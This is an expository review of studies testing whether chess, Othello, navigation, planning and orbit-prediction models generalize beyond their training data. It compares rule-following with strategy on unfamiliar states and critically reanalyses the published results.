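Testing new states requires leaving out boards instead of openings. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using the ChessBench dataset. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built ChessBench for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. It pairs each of about 528 million boards with the best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human. A few of these boards, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on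 squares of the same colour, can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece. Mészáros and colleagues removed all such boards, about 2.5 million, and trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the best move on the rest. Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move.

They distinguish between two abilities. Rule extrapolation means following the rules in situations unlike any in training, and they measure it by the share of moves that are legal. Strategy adaptation means finding good moves when the basic rules still hold but the learned strategies are less suitable. They measure it mainly by how often the network's move is Stockfish's first choice or among its top ten.

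| Boards (about 1,000 of each) | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour of square | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
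| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, with a few restrictions. The crowded boards contain the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. All the unfamiliar boards are new states under familiar rules, since extra pieces, such as a third queen, move as usual.

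Legal moves remain common in every row, but errors add up over a whole game. At a 97% legal-move rate, a player who faced 40 such positions in a row would have about a 30% chance of making no illegal moves, assuming the errors were independent.

The network failed on about one crowded board in ten, which is surprising because the rules there are so simple. Black has only a king, so White can't be in check and none of its pieces can be pinned (unable to move without exposing their own king). A legal move only has to follow the piece's normal way of moving, avoid White's own pieces and keep the kings apart. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, by contrast, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. A pinned piece appeared in 342 of those puzzles, but in many of them the best move may have had nothing to do with it.

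Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. It scored 61% of the available points in standard chess, 36% in Chess960 and 15% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Its moves were legal 99.92%, 99.36% and 95.96% of the time, respectively. In Horde, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues interpret the better results with Black as a sign that the network adapted to a new goal, but capturing pieces usually helps in standard chess too, so the network could have won those games without adapting.

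They suggest that promoted pieces may explain why 0.08% of moves in standard games were illegal. Promoted pieces can't explain most of those moves. Only 0.29% of the boards on which the network had to move were of the excluded kind, and at an error rate of 3% those boards would account for about a tenth of the illegal moves. The rest probably came from boards with an ordinary set of pieces. A score of 100% on 1,000 test boards is compatible with an error rate this small.

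Against Stockfish, where the opponents were the same in both games, the network clearly did worse in Chess960 than in standard chess. Its Lichess ratings were about the same in Chess960 (1571) and fast standard games (1550), but they are a weaker guide to the effect of shuffling the pieces because the opponents were very different. The opponents' average rating was 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess, and humans played 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones.

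### How much a matching move reveals

The network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3% on ordinary boards to about 30% on boards with too many pieces or mismatched bishops. Part of this fall may be because the network had memorised some of the ordinary boards. Ruoss and colleagues report that 14.7% of the boards in ChessBench's test set also occur in its largest training set, mostly from early in the game. Even if the network matched Stockfish on all of these, its agreement on the other boards would still be about 49%, so repeated boards cannot explain the whole fall.

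A bigger problem is that agreement depends on how many good moves there are. A player with three queens can often win in a dozen ways, so a move other than the engine's top choice may be just as good. The puzzles largely avoid this problem because Lichess selects them for having a single good move at each step. On puzzles, agreement fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%, which could be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each group. The share of puzzles that the network solved from start to finish fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. So extra queens seem to make little difference when there is only one right move. But puzzles also tend to have short, forcing solutions, so this result may not carry over to quieter positions.

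For shuffled starting positions, the high figures in the last column of the table mean little. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, which gives at most 20 legal moves, and a player who nearly always advances pawns two squares effectively chooses from only 12. A random pick from those 12 would fall in a given set of ten 83% of the time, not much less than the network's 88.8%.

The network also strongly favored standard opening moves in Chess960. It opened by advancing the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares (d4 or c4) on 695 of the 959 boards, whereas Stockfish did so on 267. By our calculation from the published move counts, a player that chose each move as often as the network did, but ignored where the pieces stood, would match Stockfish about 12% of the time. The network matched it 22.7% of the time, so it took some account of the new arrangement.

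On the crowded boards, the network may have used no strategy at all. By a rough estimate, White has about 65 legal moves on these boards, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice 1% to 2% of the time and be among its first ten about 15% of the time. The network's rates were 2% and 13.8%, no better than chance. White's advantage is so large that many of these moves would still win, even without strategy.

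### Reading a board and keeping track of one

The chess network's task is easier than Othello-GPT's in one respect, because its input is a line of text listing the contents of every square and it does not have to infer the position from a list of moves. The experiment therefore tests whether the network can apply the rules, but hardly tests whether it can infer the state of the board. The input also omits the game's history, so the network cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The network drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess.

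Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess networks that have to keep track of the position because their only input is the list of moves. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every valid sequence of moves, and none of their 24 networks was sound. They showed this by building an opponent that always plays the legal move most likely to prompt an illegal reply.

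One of the most reliable networks had learned from 16 million human games. When games began with moves from its training data, this opponent drew an illegal move from it in about 39% of them. When they began with ten random moves by each player, it did so in 67%, and with thirty each, in 86%. An opponent that moved at random drew an illegal move in 11%, 24% and 50% of games, respectively. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because it played good moves, which kept its games close to familiar ones. This fits the results with a third opponent, which played the moves the network itself preferred, replacing any that were illegal. Against this opponent, ten random moves by each player lowered the failure rate from 29% to 20%, while thirty raised it to 35%.

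Many of the networks also became very unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of a game in training. The rules for moving pieces don't change at that point, so a network that relied only on the position should not have failed there.

These rates are per game, while those of Mészáros and colleagues are per move, so they are not directly comparable. They do suggest that much of the models' reliability on strange boards depends on being shown the board.

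Even when a language model is shown the board, it doesn't need a model of the whole position to play legal moves. A rook's move is normally legal if the path is clear and the target square doesn't hold a piece of its own colour, wherever the other pieces are. A separate heuristic like this for each piece would produce legal moves on most boards, whether they had one queen or three, and would fail mainly on pins and checks. We might expect a legality rate of 97% from either a good set of these heuristics or a slightly imperfect model of the game.

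Learning these heuristics may require very broad training data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization*, trained versions of a small network on chess boards in text form, each paired with its best move. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions chose legal moves on 98.5% of positions in new checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines did so on only 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position, but the puzzle set was also 244 times larger, and training repeated the small set thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it does show that a network can train at length on correct chess moves and still choose mostly illegal ones when the positions change.

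### Keeping the rules and choosing well

A later version of the chess study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited. This may be because a move's legality depends on a few squares, and the same small arrangements recur on millions of training boards, so most of the arrangements that determine legality on an unfamiliar board also appeared in training. The quality of a move can depend on every piece at once, so adding one queen can change which moves are good and make the board an entirely new strategic problem.

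Large general-purpose language models have had more trouble following the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave several of them well-known opening positions, positions after ten random moves by each player, and boards with pieces scattered at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves on 0.2% of the opening positions, 8.2% of the positions after random moves and 51.6% of the scattered boards. More reasoning helped GPT-5 greatly on all three types, although it still played far worse on the scattered boards. Pleiss and colleagues had no access to the training data, and the scattered boards also differ in material and tactics, so novelty may not be the only cause of the worse results. Still, the much smaller network of Mészáros and colleagues made legal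 moves on at least 90% of the strangest boards it was tested on, after training on half a billion boards in the same notation.

All these tests leave the way the pieces move essentially unchanged. New rules are a harder case. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of Othello, but this does not test new rules because the networks saw every variant in training. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, used a variant of chess in which every capture also blows up the adjacent pieces. They explained this rule to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and compared the models' play on 200 boards under atomic and standard rules. They scored each move by how much it reduced the chance of winning, so equally good moves received the same score. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under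 the atomic rule. The boards were selected so that the best move differed between the two sets of rules, and a companion paper, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, reports that the effect does not appear without this selection.

The companion paper also finds that performance collapsed when the prompt left out the atomic rule, so the models were using the rule to some extent. Models repeatedly explained correctly in their written reasoning why a move was bad under the atomic rule, then chose that move. More reasoning reduced the performance gap between atomic and standard chess but did not close it.

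## Navigation and planning models forced off their usual routes

The experimenters created the strange boards in the chess experiments, but a model can also cause covariate shift in its own inputs, because each step it takes becomes part of the input for the next. A driving program that learns from recordings of a careful driver sees many views of the road from the middle of the lane and hardly any from the verge. If it drifts onto the verge, it gets a view that was rare in its training, so a second mistake becomes more likely. This is covariate shift in the strict sense because the right way to steer from each position hasn't changed.

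### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, a learner is trained to copy an expert's choices from records of them. Suppose it errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and then acts alone for T steps. If its mistakes had no effect on later situations, we would expect εT of them. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the expected number can grow as εT² instead.

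With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a learner whose mistakes had no consequences would average 0.1 mistakes per run. If the learner never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step is also wrong, about 90% of runs still contain no mistakes. The others go wrong about halfway through on average and so average about 50 mistakes, which makes the average over all runs 4.9. The average is higher still if the mistakes come early. A learner that errs on the first step in 10% of runs, and nowhere else along the expert's path, also has an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. Each of its failed runs contains 100 mistakes, so the average is 10, which equals εT².

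*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The learner drives, the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the old and new records together. After a few rounds, the training data include situations on the verge. If the learner errs in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches, its expected extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within three steps, u is at most 3, and the bound in the example is 0.3 instead of 10.

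DAgger teaches a learner to steer back from the verge by including the verge in its training data. A learner with a good model of how a car moves might steer back without such training, and the two recoveries would look the same to an observer.

Language models are in the learner's position because they read their own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total as the words arrived, one per turn. They then changed the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers, even though they were scored only on whether they had added the latest number correctly to the previous total. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was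 correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. The Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an even simpler task, numbering records as they arrived, without written reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its counts to be 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. It still applied the right rule, adding one, but to the wrong state, because it took the count from its last answer instead of from the records. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

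### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested what happens when someone else forces the unusual step. (Three of them later wrote the study with the five-position walker.) Their world is a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street means a link from one intersection to the next. Each training text gives a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E", but not the map. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of route:

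- the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides;
- "noisy" shortest routes, which are shortest once simulated traffic has lengthened some streets at random;
- random walks, whose destination is simply wherever the walk ended.

On pairs of endpoints absent from the training data, all three models gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of pairs. However, the route between a new pair may already appear as the last part of a training route. For example, if the shortest route from Harlem to Wall Street passes through Times Square, it contains the shortest route from Times Square to Wall Street.

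Like Othello-GPT, the models chose a legal next move nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole system of states and rules if it identifies exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered none of the system, as they show with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns, using any column that isn't full, until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, about 99.3% of possible boards have no full column. On those boards, a program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh always picks a legal move.

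Longer continuations show that the program ignores the board. Suppose that column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and ten on another, and that the other columns are nearly empty on both. Any single move is legal on both boards, but playing column 1 three times in a row is legal only on the second. The distinction measure uses such differences. It takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates them by continuations that are legal after only one. The compression measure takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The program would score perfectly on compression, because it treats all boards alike, but it would recover none of the continuations that distinguish them.

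The shortest-path and noisy-path models did badly on both measures. They treated equivalent sequences alike for only 10% and 5% of states, respectively, and recovered 20% and 24% of the distinguishing continuations. The random-walk model recovered nearly all of the distinguishing continuations but treated equivalent sequences alike for only half of the states.

That "half" depends on what counts as allowing a continuation. Vafa and colleagues required the model to give every turn in the continuation a probability of at least 1%. They sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a pair failed if any turn in any of them fell below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 79% on compression and still recovered 97% of the distinguishing continuations. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every cut-off, which seems a little too strong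 for the random-walk model.

In the detour test, each model wrote a route one turn at a time, but some of its turns were replaced with random legal ones. The destination always remained reachable within the length limit. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid, by the probability of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
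|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model did almost as badly as it could have. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such routes would include at least one. If a single detour always ruined a route, about 68% would stay valid, and 69% did. This matches the case in which the learner never recovers from a mistake, although here the detours were forced on the model.

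A detour takes the taxi to another intersection on the same map, and the average street occurs about 11,000 times in the shortest-path data. Only the sequence of turns was new, because no training route to that destination had left the shortest path. A model that computed the taxi's position from its turns and planned from there would have had no trouble.

### Separating variety from size and quantity

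The random-walk model had other advantages over the shortest-path model, with 17 times as many parameters and 39 times as much training text. The noisy-path model also collapsed, even though it was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much training text as the shortest-path model, so a large model size is not enough to prevent collapse.

A large model isn't necessary either. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer with 88 million parameters on the same random walks. With 75% random detours, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model made six passes through the data instead of one, which may explain why it did better. Training it to also predict its own next internal state raised the figure to 95%. Changing the training objective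 may also help when the data is narrower. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better robustness for a model trained on shortest paths, although its test replaced only 1% of turns.

The amount of text could also explain the difference, since the random-walk set was 2.8 times as large as the noisy-path set and none of these studies compared equal amounts. Variety is the likelier explanation, because it seems unlikely that 2.8 times as much of the same kind of data would raise the share of valid routes from 3% to 100% at a 10% detour rate, but the taxi experiments don't establish this.

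The same problem appeared in a model trained on Othello games. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and one on championship games. Without detours, both produced legal games every time. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the model's choices, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% for the championship model. Their compression scores were 98% and 0%, respectively. Strong players avoid bad moves, so one bad move can lead to boards that rarely occur in championship records. But the championship dataset was also much smaller, so this comparison again can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

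### An accurate map and an uncertain position

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only where a route required one. The map had flyovers and streets labelled "northwest" that ran east. As a check, they took correct routes, introduced random errors at the model's own error rate, and drew the map again. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just random mistakes by a system with a good map.

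Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read off the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. When they edited the position in the activations, the model usually turned as if the taxi were at the new position. They argue that the model fails because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on this map.

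The model made mistakes mainly in situations that were rare in training. A training walk typically started nine moves from its destination, because random walks don't get far, whereas the destinations in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves away. The model did worst when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These states made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test. In them, the model's internal signal for the taxi's position became much weaker, and the model sometimes chose a turn that was legal at some other intersection but not at the real one.

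Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed the model's tracking of the taxi's position no more than an ordinary turn did. But they always forced the turn the model rated least likely, which nearly always led away from the destination. Repeated detours therefore produced rides that were already long but still far from finished, and training had hardly covered such rides.

They dispute the compression score as well. In all 146 pairs of sequences they inspected, the model represented the same, correct intersection for both, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the sequences but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. The failures therefore seem to come from the rest of the ride, not from an inability to recognise that two sequences end in the same place. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout a ride raised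 compression from 52% to 69% and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained.

A low compression score was also hard to interpret when Vafa and colleagues gave seating puzzles to large language models in 2024. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. For the compression test, the researchers gave a model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and asked after each set whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4's answers always matched for only 21% of the states, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%.

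Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that language models can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. But the test used five further statements per state, and a single mismatch counted as failure. A model that judged statements correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would also score 21%. GPT-4 was clearly unreliable at an easy task, but the score doesn't show that it had no representation of the arrangements. The models tested are also long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

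### Planning with more blocks than in training

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compared three sources of training data for Blocksworld, a standard planning problem. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another, and it can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. The study fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, each on the same number of plans from one source: optimal plans from a conventional planning program, random walks whose last state became the goal, or random walks that never returned to a state they had already visited. The training examples had three to five blocks.

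All three models were nearly perfect on new problems with three to five blocks. Emami and colleagues then gave them problems with six to ten blocks. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the plan reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

| Fine-tuning plans | 3–5 blocks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle-free random walks | 99 | 53 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
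| Optimal plans | 100 | 59 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

Emami and colleagues emphasise that broader exploration made the models more robust. Training on cycle-free walks did work far better than training on ordinary ones, but training on optimal plans worked at least as well at every size. The gap between optimal plans and cycle-free walks is small compared with the variation between training runs, which at six blocks had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for optimal plans and 5 for cycle-free walks. Cycle-free walks may have given steadier results than optimal plans, but there is no sign that they gave better ones.

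The random-walk model's zeros are the most surprising result, because by another measure it had learned the rules best. Emami and colleagues checked, at a random point in each familiar-sized problem, whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. The random-walk model did so in 80% of cases, the cycle-free model in 36% and the optimal-plan model in 9%. But this measure favours random walks. Optimal plans never include pointless moves, so a model trained on them may learn to give a legal but pointless move almost no probability, even if it represents the move as legal. Probes of the models' internal activations support this reading, because they separated legal from illegal actions well in all three models, even with six to ten blocks.

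The random-walk model never reached the goal on the larger problems, but its plans were entirely legal in 72% of the six-block problems and 58% of the ten-block ones, compared with 64% and 10% for the optimal-plan model. The random-walk model had learned from short walks that often doubled back, so it had little practice in working steadily towards a distant arrangement. Like the chess network on crowded boards, it could follow the rules in a new situation without choosing useful moves.

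### What varied training data change

Training on random walks puts more pressure on a model to track the taxi's position than training on shortest paths does. In the shortest-path data, the start and destination normally determine the whole route, so a model can predict every turn without a general way of working out where the taxi is. In a random walk, the endpoints reveal little about the next turn, and only the turns so far show which streets are available. Random-walk training also makes detours ordinary, because the training data already contains random turns. Either effect could produce the last row of the detour table.

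The model cannot have stored the walks themselves, because a choice of about two streets at each intersection gives around 10¹⁵ walks of 50 turns from any one starting point, and the training set had only 91 million walks in total. Together with the internal evidence from Beckmann and colleagues, this is a strong case that the model learned to infer the state from the string. But the test used only streets on the training map, and the average street occurs about 450,000 times in the random-walk data. A detour therefore required only familiar facts about those streets, much like the walker's table of 13 legal moves.

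An experiment could separate the two effects by leaving one kind of detour out of otherwise varied training data. For example, the training walks might never circle a block, and the test would force the taxi to circle one. If the model handled the detour, pressure to track position would be the better explanation, because circling a block would be unfamiliar. Othello-GPT passed a roughly similar test, in which one opening was missing from its training data, although that too mainly tested new strings.

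Blocksworld with extra blocks does require new states, and broad coverage alone helped little there. Before Emami and colleagues reduced the random-walk set to match the others, its plans had 1,013 different goals. By our count, that is exactly the number of possible states with three, four or five blocks, including those in which the arm is holding a block. The full set therefore included every state of these smaller worlds as a goal, but the model trained on a sample of it reached no goals with six blocks.

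## Orbit-prediction models asked to apply the law of gravity

A taxi model has to learn thousands of streets, but one short formula describes the motion of any planet around any star. A network that had learned this formula could predict an orbit unlike any in its training data. But a network can predict orbits like those in its training data very accurately without the formula, so its accuracy on them cannot show whether it uses the formula.

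### Two ways to predict an orbit

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. A network could predict orbits in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it, or in Newton's way, by computing the force on the planet and how it bends the planet's path. For a single planet around a star of constant mass, both methods give the same answer.

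Now suppose that a planet is on a circular orbit of radius r when the sun suddenly loses half its mass M. The planet keeps the speed it had. If G is the gravitational constant, the speed needed for the old circle and the speed needed to escape from the lighter sun are given by

v² (circle, old sun) = GM / r

v² (escape, halved sun) = 2G(M/2) / r = GM / r.

The two speeds are equal, so the planet leaves and never comes back. The ellipse-fitting method predicts that the Earth would return to its starting point after a year, but by Newton's law it would then be about 3.7 times as far from the sun as it was at the start.

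The law of gravity stays the same in this example, so it is a case of covariate shift as long as the input reveals the change. If the recorded positions stop before the sun loses its mass, and the input doesn't mention the loss, no method can predict the escape. If the record continues past the loss, the later positions are enough to calculate the new mass. Three positions close together in time give the planet's acceleration, and multiplying that by the square of its distance from the sun gives G times the sun's mass.

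More data on ordinary orbits would not help distinguish between the two methods. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) make this point about learned simulators in general in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*. A network's prediction for the halved sun therefore depends on its inductive bias.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In the study that introduced the five-position walker, Vafa and colleagues also simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The training data listed the coordinates of the star and planets either every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next coordinates. On solar systems outside the training data, its R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its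 squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The test systems were new, but they came from the same simulator as the training systems. Every star had a constant mass, and every planet followed a closed ellipse. A star with half the sun's mass was at the edge of the training range. Stars that lost mass partway through an orbit and planets on escape paths were outside it.

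Vafa and colleagues did not test such a case; they tested whether the network could learn to report forces. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two positions from each of 1,000 test systems. To find what law its predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

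The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain r. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar training examples. The search found the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

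Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This seems too strong. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set, so they had no systematic differences that could have required different laws. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and the search found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network had not learned the law of gravity from the force data.

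They also ran a small test on three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. All three models are well behind current ones.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which uses arbitrary functions of the state. (Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read a network's activations.) For the walker, it works as follows:

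1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 strings of moves and label each one according to the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on these 100 examples.
4. Have this copy label a separate set of strings.
5. Repeat the process with new random labels and a fresh copy, for 100 copies in total.

For example, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. If the network's inductive bias is towards positions, each copy should give both strings the same label, whichever label position 3 received.

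The probe has two measures. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is higher when inputs with the same state get the same label. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is higher when inputs with different states get different labels across the copies. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

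The table shows some of the scores for the walker and for Othello. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the networks learned to predict which player had more discs on the board. LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and Mamba-2 is a more recent one.

| Network | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | Disc-majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
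| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 79% |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

All the pretrained networks in the table chose legal moves every time for the walker and at least 99.6% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores were much worse. For the walker, the scores were high when the line had two or three positions and fell as the line grew to five.

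This is partly because the networks tended to group states by their legal next moves. The pretrained transformer distinguished the walker's positions 2, 3 and 4, which allow the same moves, but less well than other positions. Its D-IB was 0.63 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 for pairs with different ones. In Othello, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the whole Othello board, the board was often wrong but frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. A network with such a board would pass a test of its next move but could still go wrong later in the game.

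For orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

It is less clear what a low probe score implies. Pretraining did not improve the transformer over an untrained copy on either Othello measure, yet it raised accuracy on the disc-majority task from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores also did better on this task and two others like it. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs, between accuracy and a ratio that combines the two measures. By our calculation from the published scores, all three are negative, so the networks with higher combined scores did worse on the new tasks. The Othello results therefore give little reason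 to use the probe to predict how well a network will adapt.

### Coordinates, context and two kinds of model

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to its input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. The network treated each bin as a separate token, represented by its own list of numbers. These lists were random at the start of training, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

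The network learned only roughly where each bin was. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict each bin's location from its list of numbers, the R² was about 0.86. In these representations, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map, the network could not reliably work out the distances that gravity depends on.

The bins were also coarse compared with the effect of gravity. Each was about 0.014 AU wide, and gravity changes the Earth's weekly movement by about the same amount, 0.0145 AU, from one week to the next. For Saturn, the change is about a ninetieth of a bin. A network that received weekly positions in this form could hardly have computed the force from the last few, so fitting a curve to many of them was a more promising way to predict the next position.

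Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler version of the problem, with one planet and a fixed sun. They used continuous coordinates instead of bins, so the networks no longer had to learn how the bins were laid out in space. With continuous coordinates, however, small errors built up when a network took its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet often ended up in the sun or far out in space. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this.

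Liu and colleagues then varied the context, the number of past positions that a network could use. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes of the activations recovered the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian.

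The long-context networks nevertheless predicted orbits better, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Accuracy on ordinary orbits therefore favoured the Keplerian solution, and the researchers obtained the Newtonian one by restricting the network's context. They speculate that a Newtonian model should cope better with situations far outside its training data.

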